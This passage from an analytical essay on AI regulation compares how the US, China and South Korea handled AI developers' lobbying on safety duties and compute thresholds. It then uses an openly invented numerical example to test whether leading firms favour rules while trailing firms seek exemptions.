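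The threshold is ten times the EU's. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach it only after training on about 167 trillion tokens, roughly 11 times what Meta used for its largest Llama model in 2024.

No domestic or foreign model met the standard in September 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily, though the ministry expected some to do so soon. Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* reports that when the law took effect, the government still believed no model met the standard. This claim is more reliable for Korean models than for American ones, because American developers rarely publish their training compute. Either way, American models were likely to meet the standard well before any Korean one.

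One would expect this result from a government protecting a champion that trails the leaders. The rules impose duties for the most powerful models, but none of these duties fall on the country's own companies, and foreign companies will be the first to comply. However, the ministry had another reason for the threshold, which it took from American policy. A government that wants to avoid a trade dispute with Washington might choose an American threshold even if it had no AI industry.

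It is unclear what Naver, an internet company and one of the country's main model developers, asked the ministry to do about the threshold. Requests from other businesses are better documented. CCIA (2025), an American technology industry group, asked for more precise definitions and raised concerns about transparency duties, impact assessments and how the ministry would decide which systems were "high-impact", a category based on their use. These were mostly objections to the rules for applications.

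*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that in December 2025 the ministry rejected businesses' calls to suspend the duties and kept the decree largely as drafted. The ministry did promise flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines. This compromise shows some independence from industry, but a duty that applies to no existing model and carries no immediate fine is easy for a government to defend. Min reached a similar view from the September draft in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

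### The cases side by side

| Case | What the firms asked for | What the government did | Order of events | Result for safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | OpenAI: do not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default | Opposed risk-management duties for all providers | US feedback in March, OpenAI's first Brussels meeting in June, US non-paper in October | Council put off the duties; the final law created separate ones |
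| United States, 2025 | Meta rejected the draft Code; most rivals stayed in the talks | Opposed the draft Code | Meta in February, US letter in April | Commission published the Code with a safety chapter |
| United States, 2026 | Anthropic: mandatory testing and power to block models. Later OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for limits | Left safety to the companies; Sacks preferred liability | Requests from June to December, refusals from September | No federal law |
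| China, 2026 | No documented request | Defended distillation | Developers were distilling by 2024, talks in July 2026 | No change |
| South Korea, 2025–26 | Businesses wanted duties suspended or clarified; Naver's request is unclear | Set the threshold at 10^26, kept the duties, paused fines | Draft in September, objections in autumn, law in force in January | Duties that no known Korean model meets the threshold for |

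The governments sided with their companies when the companies wanted fewer duties or protection from foreigners. The only request that a government refused outright came from the American developers, who asked for more duties. This pattern is easier to explain if governments have their own preferences and listen to companies that share them than if they simply follow their strongest companies. The Trump administration would then have looked like Meta's ally in 2025 and Anthropic's opponent in 2026 without changing its view of regulation.

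Five cases are too few to prove this, and they are not independent. South Korea copied an American number, and Washington and Beijing were reacting to each other. The American cases also mix opposition to foreign laws with decisions about domestic ones. A government that argues against a foreign law protects its exporters and gives up nothing, whereas a domestic law needs votes in Congress and an agency to enforce it.

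### Do trailing firms want exemptions and leading firms want rules?

Firms near the frontier might prefer rules they can already meet, while firms further behind prefer exemptions. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a safety law costs any developer $50 million a year. Without the law, there is a 30% chance each year that the government suddenly bars foreign customers from a developer's models for two weeks. With the law, the chance falls to 10% because officials know more about the models. Both developers in the table earn half their revenue abroad.

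| | Leading developer | Trailing developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $400 million |
| Loss from a two-week ban | $385 million | $7.7 million |
| Expected saving from the law | $77 million | $1.5 million |
| Cost of the law | $50 million | $50 million |
| Net effect | Gains $27 million | Loses about $48 million |

Both developers may be equally worried about safety, but only the larger one can also profit from the law. If the law exempted developers with revenue below $500 million, as Anthropic proposed, the smaller developer would lose nothing and have little reason to object. The calculation does not account for a sincere fear of disaster, which could lead a developer to support a law even at a loss.

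France's February 2026 request to raise the EU threshold fits this account, as do the American developers' requests that year. South Korea's threshold also fits, judging by the result, but no Korean developer is known to have asked for it. The Chinese developers don't fit neatly because, although they trail the leaders, the dispute was over their access to American models rather than an exemption from safety duties.

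OpenAI in 2022 is the hardest case to reconcile with the theory, because it was already among the leaders and still argued against strict duties for its general-purpose systems. It may have changed its view as its revenue grew and its models became more dangerous, or it may have found the EU's particular rules unsuitable. Meta had more money than almost anyone and refused to sign a Code that Mistral accepted, so being able to afford the rules does not make a company want them. Aleph Alpha was already far behind the leaders in October 2023, when it publicly accepted outside testing for closed models.
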